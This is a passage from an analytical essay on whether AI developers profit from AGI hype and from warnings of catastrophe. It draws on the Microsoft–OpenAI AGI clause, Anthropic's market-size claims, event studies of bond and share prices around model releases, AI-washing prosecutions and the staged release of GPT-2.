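The 1980s American government programme that the AI Now Institute cites as a precedent was partly a response to Japan's promise to build computers that would reason logically and converse in ordinary language. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry had launched this ten-year effort, the Fifth Generation project, in 1982. One of its most effective promoters in the United States was Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had pioneered expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), he and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could dominate computing and urged the United States to start its own national effort.

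Feigenbaum had also helped found two companies that sold this kind of technology, IntelliGenetics and Teknowledge. They could expect to benefit from an American effort whether or not the Japanese one succeeded. The Pentagon launched its Strategic Computing Initiative the year the book came out, and Britain launched a similar programme called Alvey. Pentagon officials had begun planning before the book appeared, so it was not the only cause.

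Japan spent roughly $400 million. By 1992 its researchers had built working parallel computers, but not the machines that had alarmed the Americans, and industry showed little interest in the results. The US market for expert systems had already shrunk in the late 1980s.

Feigenbaum stood to gain from the alarm, but that does not show that the gain produced his opinions. He had worked on expert systems since 1965, about fifteen years before he had a company to sell them. He seems to have believed in the technology before he had a commercial stake in it, though he was still wrong about Japan.

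A technology can succeed even after early promises about it fail. Bourne (2024), in *AI hype, promotional culture, and affective capitalism*, lists the promotion of neural computing in the late 1980s among past technology hypes. The products on sale in 1988 were overhyped, but neural networks later became the basis of ChatGPT and Claude.

### AGI in OpenAI's fundraising

At an event in 2019, a journalist asked Altman how OpenAI planned to make money. "We have no idea how we may one day generate revenue," he replied. He had told investors that OpenAI would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it to work out how to earn them a return. The audience laughed, but Altman said he believed it.

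According to Merchant, OpenAI had no business model before it released its well-known products, and the pursuit of AGI served in place of one. He says the idea attracted investment, helped sell software to companies and gave researchers a reason to join. He also points out that John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" partly to raise money. McCarthy recalled in 1973 that he did so because "we were trying to get money for a summer study".

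Merchant also compares OpenAI's use of the term "AGI" with the dates of its fundraising. The company spoke of "human-level AI" when it launched in 2015. It put AGI at the centre of its charter in April 2018, two months after announcing that Musk was leaving. In March 2019 it created a for-profit arm, and that July it put "beneficial AGI" in the headline of its announcement of Microsoft's first $1 billion investment. Merchant concludes that OpenAI used the term most often at crucial moments in its fundraising or when it wanted to remind the media what was at stake.

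Merchant notes that OpenAI and Microsoft did not explicitly mention AGI when they announced their $10 billion partnership in January 2023, so the largest deal in his timeline does not fit the pattern. He also does not count how often OpenAI used the term in quieter months, and a company that is nearly always raising money will usually be close to a funding round when it says anything. The 2017 calculation offers another explanation, that OpenAI talked about AGI and sought billions because its leaders had decided to build AGI and found that it would cost billions.

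Merchant considers it "immaterial" whether the founders believed in the risks of AI, because the risks served as marketing either way. That is reasonable if the only question is whether the belief is profitable. His picture of a company with a story instead of a business fits OpenAI in 2019 much better than the leading developers now. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

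### The AGI clause

For several years, Microsoft had a contractual right to use OpenAI's technology commercially, but it would lose that right once OpenAI achieved AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison traced this provision through OpenAI's public statements. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies".

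Lawyers could dispute whether a machine outperforms people at "most" valuable work. A later agreement, whose details The Information reported in December 2024, set a financial threshold instead. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure again. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft received a 27% stake worth around $135 billion, Fortune reported, and kept access to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any that the panel verified as AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first.

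Six months later, OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that it would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive.

Under the original terms, OpenAI would no longer have to share its best technology with Microsoft after declaring AGI, so OpenAI gained from declaring it and Microsoft gained from denying it. But Microsoft also profited when customers and shareholders thought OpenAI was advancing quickly. Microsoft was therefore best off if people believed AGI was coming but could not establish that it had arrived. The $100 billion threshold protected Microsoft further, because OpenAI could not end the arrangement by releasing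 a capable system that earned little.

Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI also gave it a reason to welcome a declaration of AGI. If a verified declaration had raised OpenAI's value by a hypothetical $100 billion, Microsoft's stake would have gained $27 billion. But Microsoft would still have wanted the panel to reject the declaration if the rights it stood to lose were worth more than that.

The clause is limited evidence of what the two companies believed. Microsoft could have agreed to give up its rights when AGI arrived even if it thought AGI was a fantasy, since it would then have expected to lose nothing. OpenAI might have wanted the clause because it expected AGI or because it wanted a way out of the partnership, which it never used. In January 2025, Altman said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, a remark that the AI Now Institute cites as part of the industry's sales pitch. Such a claim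 could impress investors without triggering anything in the contract.

### Recruits

OpenAI wanted to hire leading researchers away from well-paid jobs at companies such as Google, and its founders thought about how its mission would sound to these recruits. In November 2015, Musk suggested two versions of the launch announcement, a general one for the public and a longer, more technical one for recruiting. He saw "a lot of value to having the public root for us to succeed", according to an email that Merchant quotes.

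AI companies that offer researchers a mission still pay them a lot. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 and that its competitors offer top engineers eight or nine figures. Companies would hardly pay so much if the chance to build AGI were enough to attract people, though it may still matter to someone choosing between two similar offers.

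AI companies that pay in shares can also hire believers more cheaply. Suppose a company offers an engineer shares worth $1 million at the current price. If she expects the company to become five times as valuable, she will value the offer at $5 million, while a sceptic may value it at less than $1 million. The company can therefore hire her with fewer shares than it would need to hire the sceptic. Because believers value these offers more, they have another reason to join AI companies, even if recruiters never ask about their views.

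Promises to recruits also create obligations, because researchers who join for a mission can leave when they think the company has abandoned it, and investors may fund them to start a competitor. Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, reportedly because of concerns about the Microsoft partnership, and by May 2021 he had announced Anthropic with $124 million in funding.

### A $30 trillion market

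In August 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market was worth more than $30 trillion. A total addressable market is the annual revenue a company would have if it captured every possible sale in its market, not a forecast, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate*. Anthropic reportedly based the figure on all the work that AI models could do, rather than on what companies spend on software. The figure was meant to help justify a high valuation and continued heavy spending on infrastructure, according to Chang (2026) in *Anthropic prepares IPO pitch centered on a $30 trillion AI market*.

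Other companies had made similar estimates. Uber put its market at $6 trillion in 2019 by counting the value of all travel by private car and public transport. Musk's SpaceX claimed a market of $28.5 trillion in 2026, including $26.5 trillion from AI, according to Bao's (2026) summary of the Journal's report for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. Bao adds that Anthropic's figure was still under discussion. For comparison, the 191 technology companies in a broad American share index had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion the previous year.

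Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, called Anthropic's figure absurd because the whole American economy produces $32.5 trillion a year. The comparison is a little unfair, since Anthropic sells abroad and the world economy produces about $120 trillion. A more serious problem is that the estimate appears to value work at what people now earn for it. If AI did all that work for a tenth of the price, a company with every customer in the world would take in $3 trillion. Alex Brunicki, an investor who spoke to Nolan, expected cheaper specialised models to make it harder for Anthropic to win a large share of the market.

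Brunicki thought that professional investors would treat the $30 trillion figure as a kind of mission statement and build their own forecasts from contracts, products and near-term sales. Small investors, he said, were more likely to take it literally. Anthropic reportedly hoped to reach close to $200 billion in annual sales within a few years, which is less than 1% of its claimed market. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Investors Disturbed by Anthropic's Financial Data* that after a new investor presentation in October, even some of Anthropic's backers questioned whether it could ever reach its $2 trillion target valuation. Market data would be needed to show how far share prices respond to such claims.

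### Deep hype

Large promises about future AI can last a long time without proof. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) tries to explain why. Ordinary hype usually surrounds a particular product or breakthrough and fades fairly soon. "Deep hype" is his term for a long-running promise to transform civilisation at some undefined date. Because the date is undefined, the promise is almost impossible to check in the present.

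He finds nine arenas of uncertainty that sustain the promise of AGI. Four concern AGI itself: what the term means, what AGI would do, when it would arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, rivalry between states, human survival and ethics. This vagueness lets promoters renew the story when one version disappoints. Venture capitalists are an ideal audience for it because they fund risky young companies in the hope of a few enormous successes.

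Belsunces Gonçalves drew on selected statements and documents from prominent people in AGI, some of which he found with ChatGPT's help. These sources can show that executives made these claims and that the claims fit together, but not how typical the claims are, because he gives no rule for selecting them. He also has no data on whether investors acted on the claims. He writes that shifting timelines "often reflect funding cycles" but doesn't compare the forecasts with the dates of funding rounds. He also wrongly places the open letter of March 2023 six days after a Senate hearing that took place that May.

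Some of his own examples weaken his claim that AGI is an "ever-receding" horizon, like nuclear fusion. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In 2024 Amodei said it could come as early as 2026, or much later, and in 2025 Hassabis said it would begin to happen in 2030. These predictions are specific enough to be proved wrong, and their dates stayed roughly the same over those fourteen years instead of moving further away.

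Bareis (2026) is more explicit about his selection of sources in *Ask Me Anything*, a study of how ChatGPT became a sensation. He examined the websites of six chatbots, statements by 17 prominent men and articles in The New York Times from November 2022 to August 2024. He stresses that promoters cannot create hype alone, since journalists and users have to spread it. He defines hype as "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible", so anyone who calls an AI claim hype in his sense has already judged it implausible.

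### What the word "hype" leaves out

Some critics of the industry think the argument about hype is a distraction. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer define hype as a false promise that an AI tool can do something or soon will. They agree that hype is common, but argue that exposing false technical claims does little about what governments and employers already do with AI.

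One of Blix and Glimmer's examples is the State Department's use of AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of foreigners whose speech the department dislikes. The software will certainly flag some of the wrong people. Blix and Glimmer argue that these mistakes help the department if it wants to deport more people and frighten others into silence, because nobody can be sure of being safe. Proving that the software is less accurate than its makers claim would therefore not show that it fails at its purpose.

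Another objection is that AI companies can exaggerate and still have a valuable product. According to CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype*, AI has some features of a bubble, such as inflated valuations. But unlike in earlier technology bubbles, the leading companies have substantial revenue, and AI's abilities, from protein folding to mathematical reasoning, are clearly demonstrated. An investor who sees that a company has exaggerated still has to work out by how much. If Anthropic's true market were a tenth of the size it reportedly planned to claim, it would still be larger than the combined revenue of those 191 technology companies.

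For their last example, wages, Blix and Glimmer compare AI to cheap furniture and fast fashion, which took over much of their markets by being somewhat worse and much less expensive. An employer who can threaten to replace paralegals with mediocre software may be able to pay them less without replacing anyone. "Unless you’re a venture capitalist, you aren’t the target of the AI advertisement," they write; workers are the target of the threat. But the threat works only if the paralegals believe it, and developers make it more credible when they exaggerate what the software can do, so the critics of hype and their critics have more in common here than Blix and Glimmer acknowledge.

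## Do financial markets reward belief in transformative AI?

If developers gain when investors expect transformative AI, some of that gain should show up in market prices. The public could not buy shares in either OpenAI or Anthropic until November 2026, so economists mostly studied bond prices and other companies' share prices around the times when developers released new models.

### How an event study works

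An event study compares how an asset's price moved around an event with how it would probably have moved without the event. Suppose a share usually moves 1.5% when the whole market moves 1%. If the market falls 2% on the day of an announcement and the share falls 5%, a researcher would expect a 3% fall anyway and attribute the other two percentage points, the "abnormal return", to the announcement. A single event proves little because other things happen on the same day, so researchers average over many events and check how often randomly chosen dates give an equally large result. The method detects only surprises, since investors who expect an announcement trade on it beforehand. It also cannot separate the effects of two pieces of news that always arrive together.

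### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) applied the method to US government bonds because AI does not directly affect what these bonds pay. A change in a bond's yield, the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price, should therefore reflect people's expectations for the economy more than their hopes for particular companies.

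The July 2026 version of their study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these dates and stayed lower for about six weeks. At some maturities, the average fall was more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points). The fall usually began ten to fifteen trading days before the release. Leaks may explain the early start, since developers often let outsiders test a model before its release.

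To distinguish releases that impressed people from those that disappointed them, Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, including the arrival of general AI. The median forecast date for general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17.

The authors then drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the random sets matched the result for the 17 releases about 0.7% of the time using fifteen trading days either side of each date, and 4% of the time using thirty. A second test, which shifted the bond data in time but kept the release dates, gave 3% and 12%, so the evidence for the longer period is weaker.

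More than half the releases came in 2025, and many of the periods around them overlap. The paper separates the overlapping effects by assuming that they add up and are the same for every release. The pattern remains after dropping any one release or controlling for economic surprises and the mood of the news. Dropping two or three releases doesn't change its direction, but some combinations make it statistically insignificant.

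### Why theory predicts the opposite

Simple economic theory predicts that yields should rise when people come to expect transformative AI. Someone who expects to be much richer in twenty years has less reason to save today, so borrowers must offer a higher rate to attract savings. Someone who expects to be dead has even less reason to save. Leaving out uncertainty, the theory gives the real interest rate as roughly

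*r* = *ρ* + *λ* + *γg*

Here *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *λ* is the yearly probability that money stops mattering, either because everyone is dead or because everyone has all they want. *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

With *γ* set at 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered *λ* by 0.098 points, or did some of both. Over 30 releases, the total is 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of *λ*. Taken literally, these results mean that three years of AI progress led investors to expect a poorer future, or to think both extinction and utopia less likely. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

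They could partly test whether investors had become less afraid of extinction. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-protected Treasury bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect the ratio of their prices. For long-dated bonds, the ratio changed around the time of releases, so a change in extinction risk cannot be the whole explanation.

Other economists have tried to reconcile falling yields with optimism about AI. In Caleb Maresca's model, AI enriches people who own shares, while the people whose saving sets bond prices expect to lose income and save more as a precaution, which lowers yields. Ricardo Caballero notes that rich households save a larger part of what they gain. If AI mainly enriches them, they will look for somewhere safe to put the money, and the extra demand for bonds will lower yields.

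Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth would make the US government a safer borrower. They use official budget estimates that productivity growth 0.1 percentage points slower each year for a decade would reduce government revenue by $572 billion but mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Applying the same reasoning to faster growth, they calculate that an extra 0.1 points would raise the value of existing government debt by $1.3 trillion. They put the resulting fall in yields at about 70 basis points in one place and 101 in another, so the size of the effect is uncertain even by their own account. There is also some evidence against their argument. If investors had come to see the government as safer, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found that its price mostly did not respond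 to the releases.

None of these explanations clearly explains why yields didn't rise around the 13 disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest these releases were only mildly disappointing. On a different Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 still rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around them, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17.

The study is decent evidence that bond investors take large effects from AI seriously, but weak evidence that they reward developers. A yield that is 0.1 percentage points lower makes a dollar due in twenty years worth about 2% more today, which helps any company whose profits lie far in the future, such as a forestry company. The study also found that for most of the period around each release, the S&P 500, a broad index of American shares, and Nvidia each moved much as they did around random dates.

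### Open and closed models

All 30 releases were of closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open-weight models from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, and covered 23 open and 24 closed releases. Yields on 30-year Treasury bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points compared with their trend from fifteen trading days before a closed release to fifteen days after it. They rose by 11 to 15 basis points around open releases. When Björkegren combined the two kinds, the effect was close to zero.

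The 27 to 30 basis point difference between open and closed releases is the most reliable of these results. The rise around open releases is borderline significant, and in some of his checks he could not distinguish it from the trend.

These results make it harder to read bond yields as a measure of belief in transformative AI. AGI forecasts shifted similarly around open and closed releases, but yields moved in opposite directions. Björkegren also found no clear difference between releases that brought the forecast forward and those that pushed it back, the distinction that mattered in Andrews and Farboodi's sample. Investors may care less about how soon AGI comes than about who will profit from it. Open models might also lead many ordinary companies to borrow for their own AI systems, which would push interest rates up. Or the two kinds of release may have coincided with different economic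 news by chance, which is hard to rule out with about two dozen of each.

### Shares with more and less exposure to AI

Shares are closer to the developers' own interests than bonds are. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured the weekly growth of AI use from January 2024 to April 2026, using records from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 models. They estimated how strongly each company's share price had moved with AI use over the previous 13 weeks, then sorted the companies into five groups by this exposure. The most exposed group went on to earn 0.6 percentage points more a week than the least exposed, or about 31 percentage points a year before compounding.

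The gap widened when a leading developer released a model. Borri and his co-authors compared 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI with 36 by smaller developers. Between five days before a release and ten days after it, the most exposed shares outperformed by up to about 3.5% for releases by leading developers and about 2% for the others. From the day of a leading developer's release to five days later, the gap was 1.7%. Adjusting for other known patterns in share returns reduced it to 0.9%, which is only marginally significant.

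Excitement about new models does not seem to explain the whole gap, which was still 0.34% in weeks when no leading developer released one. Controlling for how often people searched Google for AI when estimating exposure also did not shrink the gap. Both results suggest that investors were responding to something more than publicity, such as growing use of the products.

But the list of exposed companies is odd. AppLovin, which makes advertising software, ranks first among large American companies, and the travel website Expedia is also near the top. AMD, which sells AI processors, is among the most negatively exposed. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, and its customers are probably more technical than most. Two years is also a short time to judge share returns, especially when AI was improving so quickly.

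### News about AI risk

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) tests whether investors earn a different return on shares that are sensitive to news about AI risk. Shen used software to find recurring topics in 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 that mentioned both AI and a word for risk. Shen then matched the topics to seven categories of AI risk by similarity of wording. Four categories received enough weight to produce a daily index: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm.

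Only the misinformation index was reliably linked to returns. The shares most sensitive to that index earned about half a percent more a month than the least sensitive, after standard adjustments. But its name is misleading, because the index comes from part of a single topic and its peaks coincide with news about policy, such as the European Union's AI Act, American executive orders and the companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen interprets it as a measure of how clear AI policy has become. If that is right, investors care about how governments will regulate AI. This matters to the shared-interest argument, in which regulation is the main drawback weighed against the gains from belief.

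The category that covers failures of AI systems, including the most catastrophic ones, received no weight, so Shen could not test whether news about extinction affects share prices. One headline in the sample does report a leading AI researcher's continuing concern about human extinction, but the software grouped such articles with others and matched the combined topics to different categories.

### Prices after the warnings of September 2026

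Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September 2026, and Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development on Saturday 12 September. On Monday, the next trading day, the main index of American semiconductor shares fell 5.86% and Nvidia fell 3.36%, according to 정's *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향* (2026). The S&P 500 fell 0.48%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). If Nvidia's shares normally move about twice as much as the market, they would have fallen about 1% anyway, which leaves an abnormal return of about −2.4%. In Tokyo, SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10%, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026).

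Some AI developers' shares rose on Monday morning, with Alphabet, Google's parent company, gaining almost 2% and Meta about 1.4%, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. Gil Luria, an analyst she interviewed, said that if AI progress slows, these companies can stop building data centres and collect the profits from those they already have, while Nvidia loses its customers. On this account, Meta's owners gained from the prospect of a slowdown that Mark Zuckerberg refused to support. Luria doubted that the slowdown would happen, because no laboratory had stopped training models.

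Investors seem to have treated the weekend's statements as news about spending on chips. They could have sold Nvidia for that reason whether or not they thought AI might kill anyone, so the fall does not show how they react to a warning by itself. Other bad news arrived at about the same time. Oil cost more than $105 a barrel, the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds touched 5%, and traders put the chance of an interest-rate rise that week at around 90%. Sam Altman had also just said that OpenAI would not go public until 2027, which might have hurt SoftBank even if Amodei had written nothing.

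The episode is still evidence against the view that frightening statements reliably make AI companies more valuable. Prices from the days between Coxon's resignation and Amodei's request for a slowdown would be more informative, because investors had by then heard the warning but not the request.

### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The company had planned to charge $70 to $78, and private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Its value rose by more than half in six months, even though Amodei had called for a slowdown and the prospectus warned of existential risk.

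The warnings may have helped, or investors may have ignored them because business was so good. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) put the company's revenue at $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $4.6 billion in all of 2025. According to earlier reports, Anthropic hoped to reach nearly $200 billion in annual sales within a few years. A $1.5 trillion valuation would be 7.5 times that amount, a multiple investors have often paid for successful software companies. Buyers could pay that price without expecting AGI, as long as they expected sales to grow about sixfold.

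The price was also very unstable. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and rose as high as $114.99 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026) before closing at about $97. They traded at around $86 the next day (Nolan, *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading*, 2026). On 24 November they fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91, below the $83 offer price (Faisal, *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*, 2026). The cause of that day's fall was not immediately clear, according to Inquisitr (*Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off*, 2026).

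Anthropic's share price fell by about a third from its highest point to its lowest in four trading days. Investors are very unlikely to have changed their beliefs about transformative AI that much in less than a week. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) mentions several more ordinary worries, including the industry's debts, Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia and the election of legislators who oppose data centres.

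Anthropic keeps the $81.3 billion it raised no matter what happens to its share price. A company selling shares benefits most from investors' optimism on the day it sets the price. Later price falls still hurt it by making it more expensive to raise more money and to pay staff in shares.

### AI washing

Some companies have tried to profit from the label "AI" without having the technology, a practice usually called AI washing. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025 it acted against Presto Automation, which had overstated how well its software could take orders at drive-through restaurants without human help.

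A larger case followed in April 2025, when federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. Nate had raised more than $42 million. Prosecutors alleged that Saniger told investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were doing it by hand and the automation rate was effectively zero.

The AI label seems to attract money. In 2019 the London investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 supposed AI start-ups in Europe and found no evidence of significant AI in about 40% of them. It also reported that AI start-ups raised 15% to 50% more than other software companies. That comparison does not show that the label caused the difference, since AI companies may need more money or have better prospects.

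An older study comes closer to isolating the effect of a label. In 2001 the economists Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau looked at 95 companies that had changed their names to include ".com" during the internet boom. Their shares had abnormal returns of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement, and companies that did little business on the internet gained as well. Investors learn almost nothing about a company's technology from a name change, so the gain is hard to explain except by the label.

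AI-washing cases are weaker evidence about claims of transformative AI because they concern what a product does now. Nate's investors only had to believe that software could fill in an online order form, which investigators can check against company records. A forecast of superintelligence is harder to prosecute because there are no such records, and a prosecutor would usually have to show that the speaker did not believe it. The cases also involve small companies with little or no working AI, so they do not show how much talk of AGI adds to the value of a company such as Anthropic, whose AI works.

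### Separating talk from technology

The main weakness of the release studies is that they cannot show how much developers gain by talking about the future, because a release also gives investors new information about what the model can do. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview in September 2024, investors could read the company's statements about the future and try the model themselves. If prices moved because the model was good at mathematics, they would have moved even if OpenAI's executives had said nothing.

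A better event study would use statements instead of releases. Researchers would choose in advance which interviews and essays to count, leaving out any that came within a few weeks of a new model or a financial report. They would sort the statements into promises, warnings and calls for regulation, and compare prices in the minutes before and after each one. Anthropic's listing makes this possible for a leading developer whose whole business is AI, but it would take time. If the company's abnormal daily returns have a standard deviation of 4%, researchers who used daily prices would need about 125 statements to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 1%. Price changes measured over minutes would be less noisy, so researchers would need fewer statements.

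Even then, an executive's forecast could move prices because investors suspect he has seen an unreleased model. Researchers could avoid this problem with an experiment. They could give 1,000 professional investors $1,000 each to divide between Anthropic shares and a fund that tracks the whole market, and show them all the same facts about Anthropic's products and finances. A quarter would see nothing else. Another quarter would also read a forecast of transformative AI that Amodei had already published, another quarter a warning of extinction, and the rest the same warning with a call to slow down.

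If the percentage of the money that people put into Anthropic had a standard deviation of 30 points, groups of 250 would give the researchers an 80% chance of detecting a 7.5-point difference between any two groups. They could then test whether promises and warnings attract money equally well, as the shared-interest argument assumes, and whether a warning puts investors off only when it comes with a request to slow down. The experiment would cost about $1 million plus expenses, or less if the investors returned the shares.

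## Why would a company warn that its product could kill everyone?

Critics of AI developers say the companies warn of catastrophe because a dangerous product sounds powerful. On this view, a frightening essay by Dario Amodei promotes his company's models just as a good test result would.

### How danger could advertise power

The argument has five steps:

1. A developer warns that its technology could end civilisation.
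2. Listeners assume that the developer knows what it is talking about.
3. They conclude that anything able to end civilisation must be able to do office work.
4. They buy the product, or shares in the company.
5. They prefer the developer that warned them, because it seems the most careful.

Serazio sums up the third step by saying that if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails". He also applies the argument to investors, writing that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, because otherwise it is unclear what investors are paying for.

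The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a harsher version of the argument in *The AI Con*. They describe a US Senate forum in late 2023 at which Senator Chuck Schumer asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will kill everyone. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna think such numbers come from fantasy instead of data. They also think talk of doom makes the people who build AI look powerful, "if not godlike", and distracts from the harm AI does now.

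Their book offers a possible explanation of how warnings of catastrophe could raise expectations for office software. Companies use the label "AI" for many different technologies, from photo sharpening to chatbots. Bender and Hanna argue that people then imagine one "intelligence" behind all of them, so people who are impressed by one more readily accept another. A manager who has read about a rogue superintelligence might therefore expect more from software that sorts invoices.

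Bender and Hanna call AI a "con", so their version of the argument holds only if AI's power is largely imaginary. AI has become far more capable since they finished their book in late 2024. Serazio's version is easier to defend because it can be true even if the danger is real and the warnings are sincere.

The inference from danger to usefulness is weaker than it sounds. A virus could kill millions of people and be of no use to a business. The inference is more plausible for AI, since most stories of AI catastrophe involve a system that can plan, persuade people and write software, all of which a business could use. But the warnings are mostly about future systems, and customers are deciding whether to buy the current one. Investors have more reason to be impressed because they are paying for the future systems too.

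How customers react to a warning also depends on the kind of danger the company describes. If a developer warns that criminals could use its model to rob banks, customers may worry, but they also hear that the model is skilled. A warning that the model may ignore instructions will probably drive customers away, because the developer is describing a product that does not work properly.

Customers and investors might react differently to a warning. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI system can do work worth $100,000 a year, and a 1% chance a year that it will cause $2 million of damage. The system's expected value to the firm is $30,000 a year. If a warning raises the first probability to 60% and the second to 2%, that value falls to $20,000, even though the firm now thinks the system is more capable. A shareholder in the developer can lose no more than she paid for her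 shares, so she may care mainly about the extra capability.

Developers do not seem to use fear when they advertise to the public. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The advertisers suggest using AI to organise a book club, write a child's fan letter or help with a eulogy. If these companies thought that fear of extinction sold subscriptions, it would probably appear in their commercials.

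### Experiments on warnings

Psychologists have found that warnings can make some products more attractive. In 1996 Brad Bushman and Angela Stack reported that warning labels increased people's interest in violent television programmes.

In an experiment published in 2013 that is closer to the case of AI, Yael Steinhart, Ziv Carmon and Yaacov Trope showed people advertisements, some with a warning about side effects, for products such as cigarettes. The warning reduced purchases when people expected to receive the product soon, but increased them when people expected to wait for months. The researchers argued that people who expected a longer wait paid less attention to the side effects and more to the seller's honesty. A catastrophe that may happen in several years is also distant, so a warning about it might make a developer seem trustworthy without scaring away its customers.

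These results may not carry over to AI. Smoking mostly endangers the smoker, whereas AI developers warn of a danger that extends to people who never bought the product. Small psychology experiments from those years have also often failed to replicate. An experiment on AI would have to measure separately how capable people think a product is and how much they would pay for it, because a warning could make the product seem more capable but also make people less willing to pay for it.

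### GPT-2

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but released only a much smaller version. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and had learned to predict text from about eight million web pages. In one of OpenAI's examples, it continued a prompt about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes as a fluent news report. OpenAI warned that people could use such a model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam and abuse.

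Newspapers soon reported on an AI that might be too dangerous to release. Many researchers were scornful. Anima Anandkumar, who directed research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while preventing other scientists from reproducing its work. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University titled his blog post about the affair "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues".

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published their own copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing power. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Holding back the full model for the last three months had kept very little from the public. Readers in a Cornell University survey gave its text an average credibility score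 of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version, which was half its size.

The timing fits the advertising theory fairly well, since Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI five months after the announcement. OpenAI had nothing to sell until June 2020, so the publicity could have helped it only with investors, recruits and officials. But the decision annoyed many of the researchers OpenAI might have wanted to hire.

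Alexander describes two factions inside OpenAI in these years. One cared about safety and was led by Amodei, who constantly insisted that the company's work was too dangerous to release. The other cared more about business and usually won. If withholding models had been an obvious way to raise money, the business faction should have been the one asking for it. But its members might have become more enthusiastic about the idea once they saw the headlines.

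OpenAI was wrong about GPT-2 but roughly right about how the technology would develop. By late 2024 NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, had counted more than 1,000 sites that published AI-generated news with little or no human oversight. The sites' owners could use much better models than GPT-2 at very low cost.

### Claude Mythos

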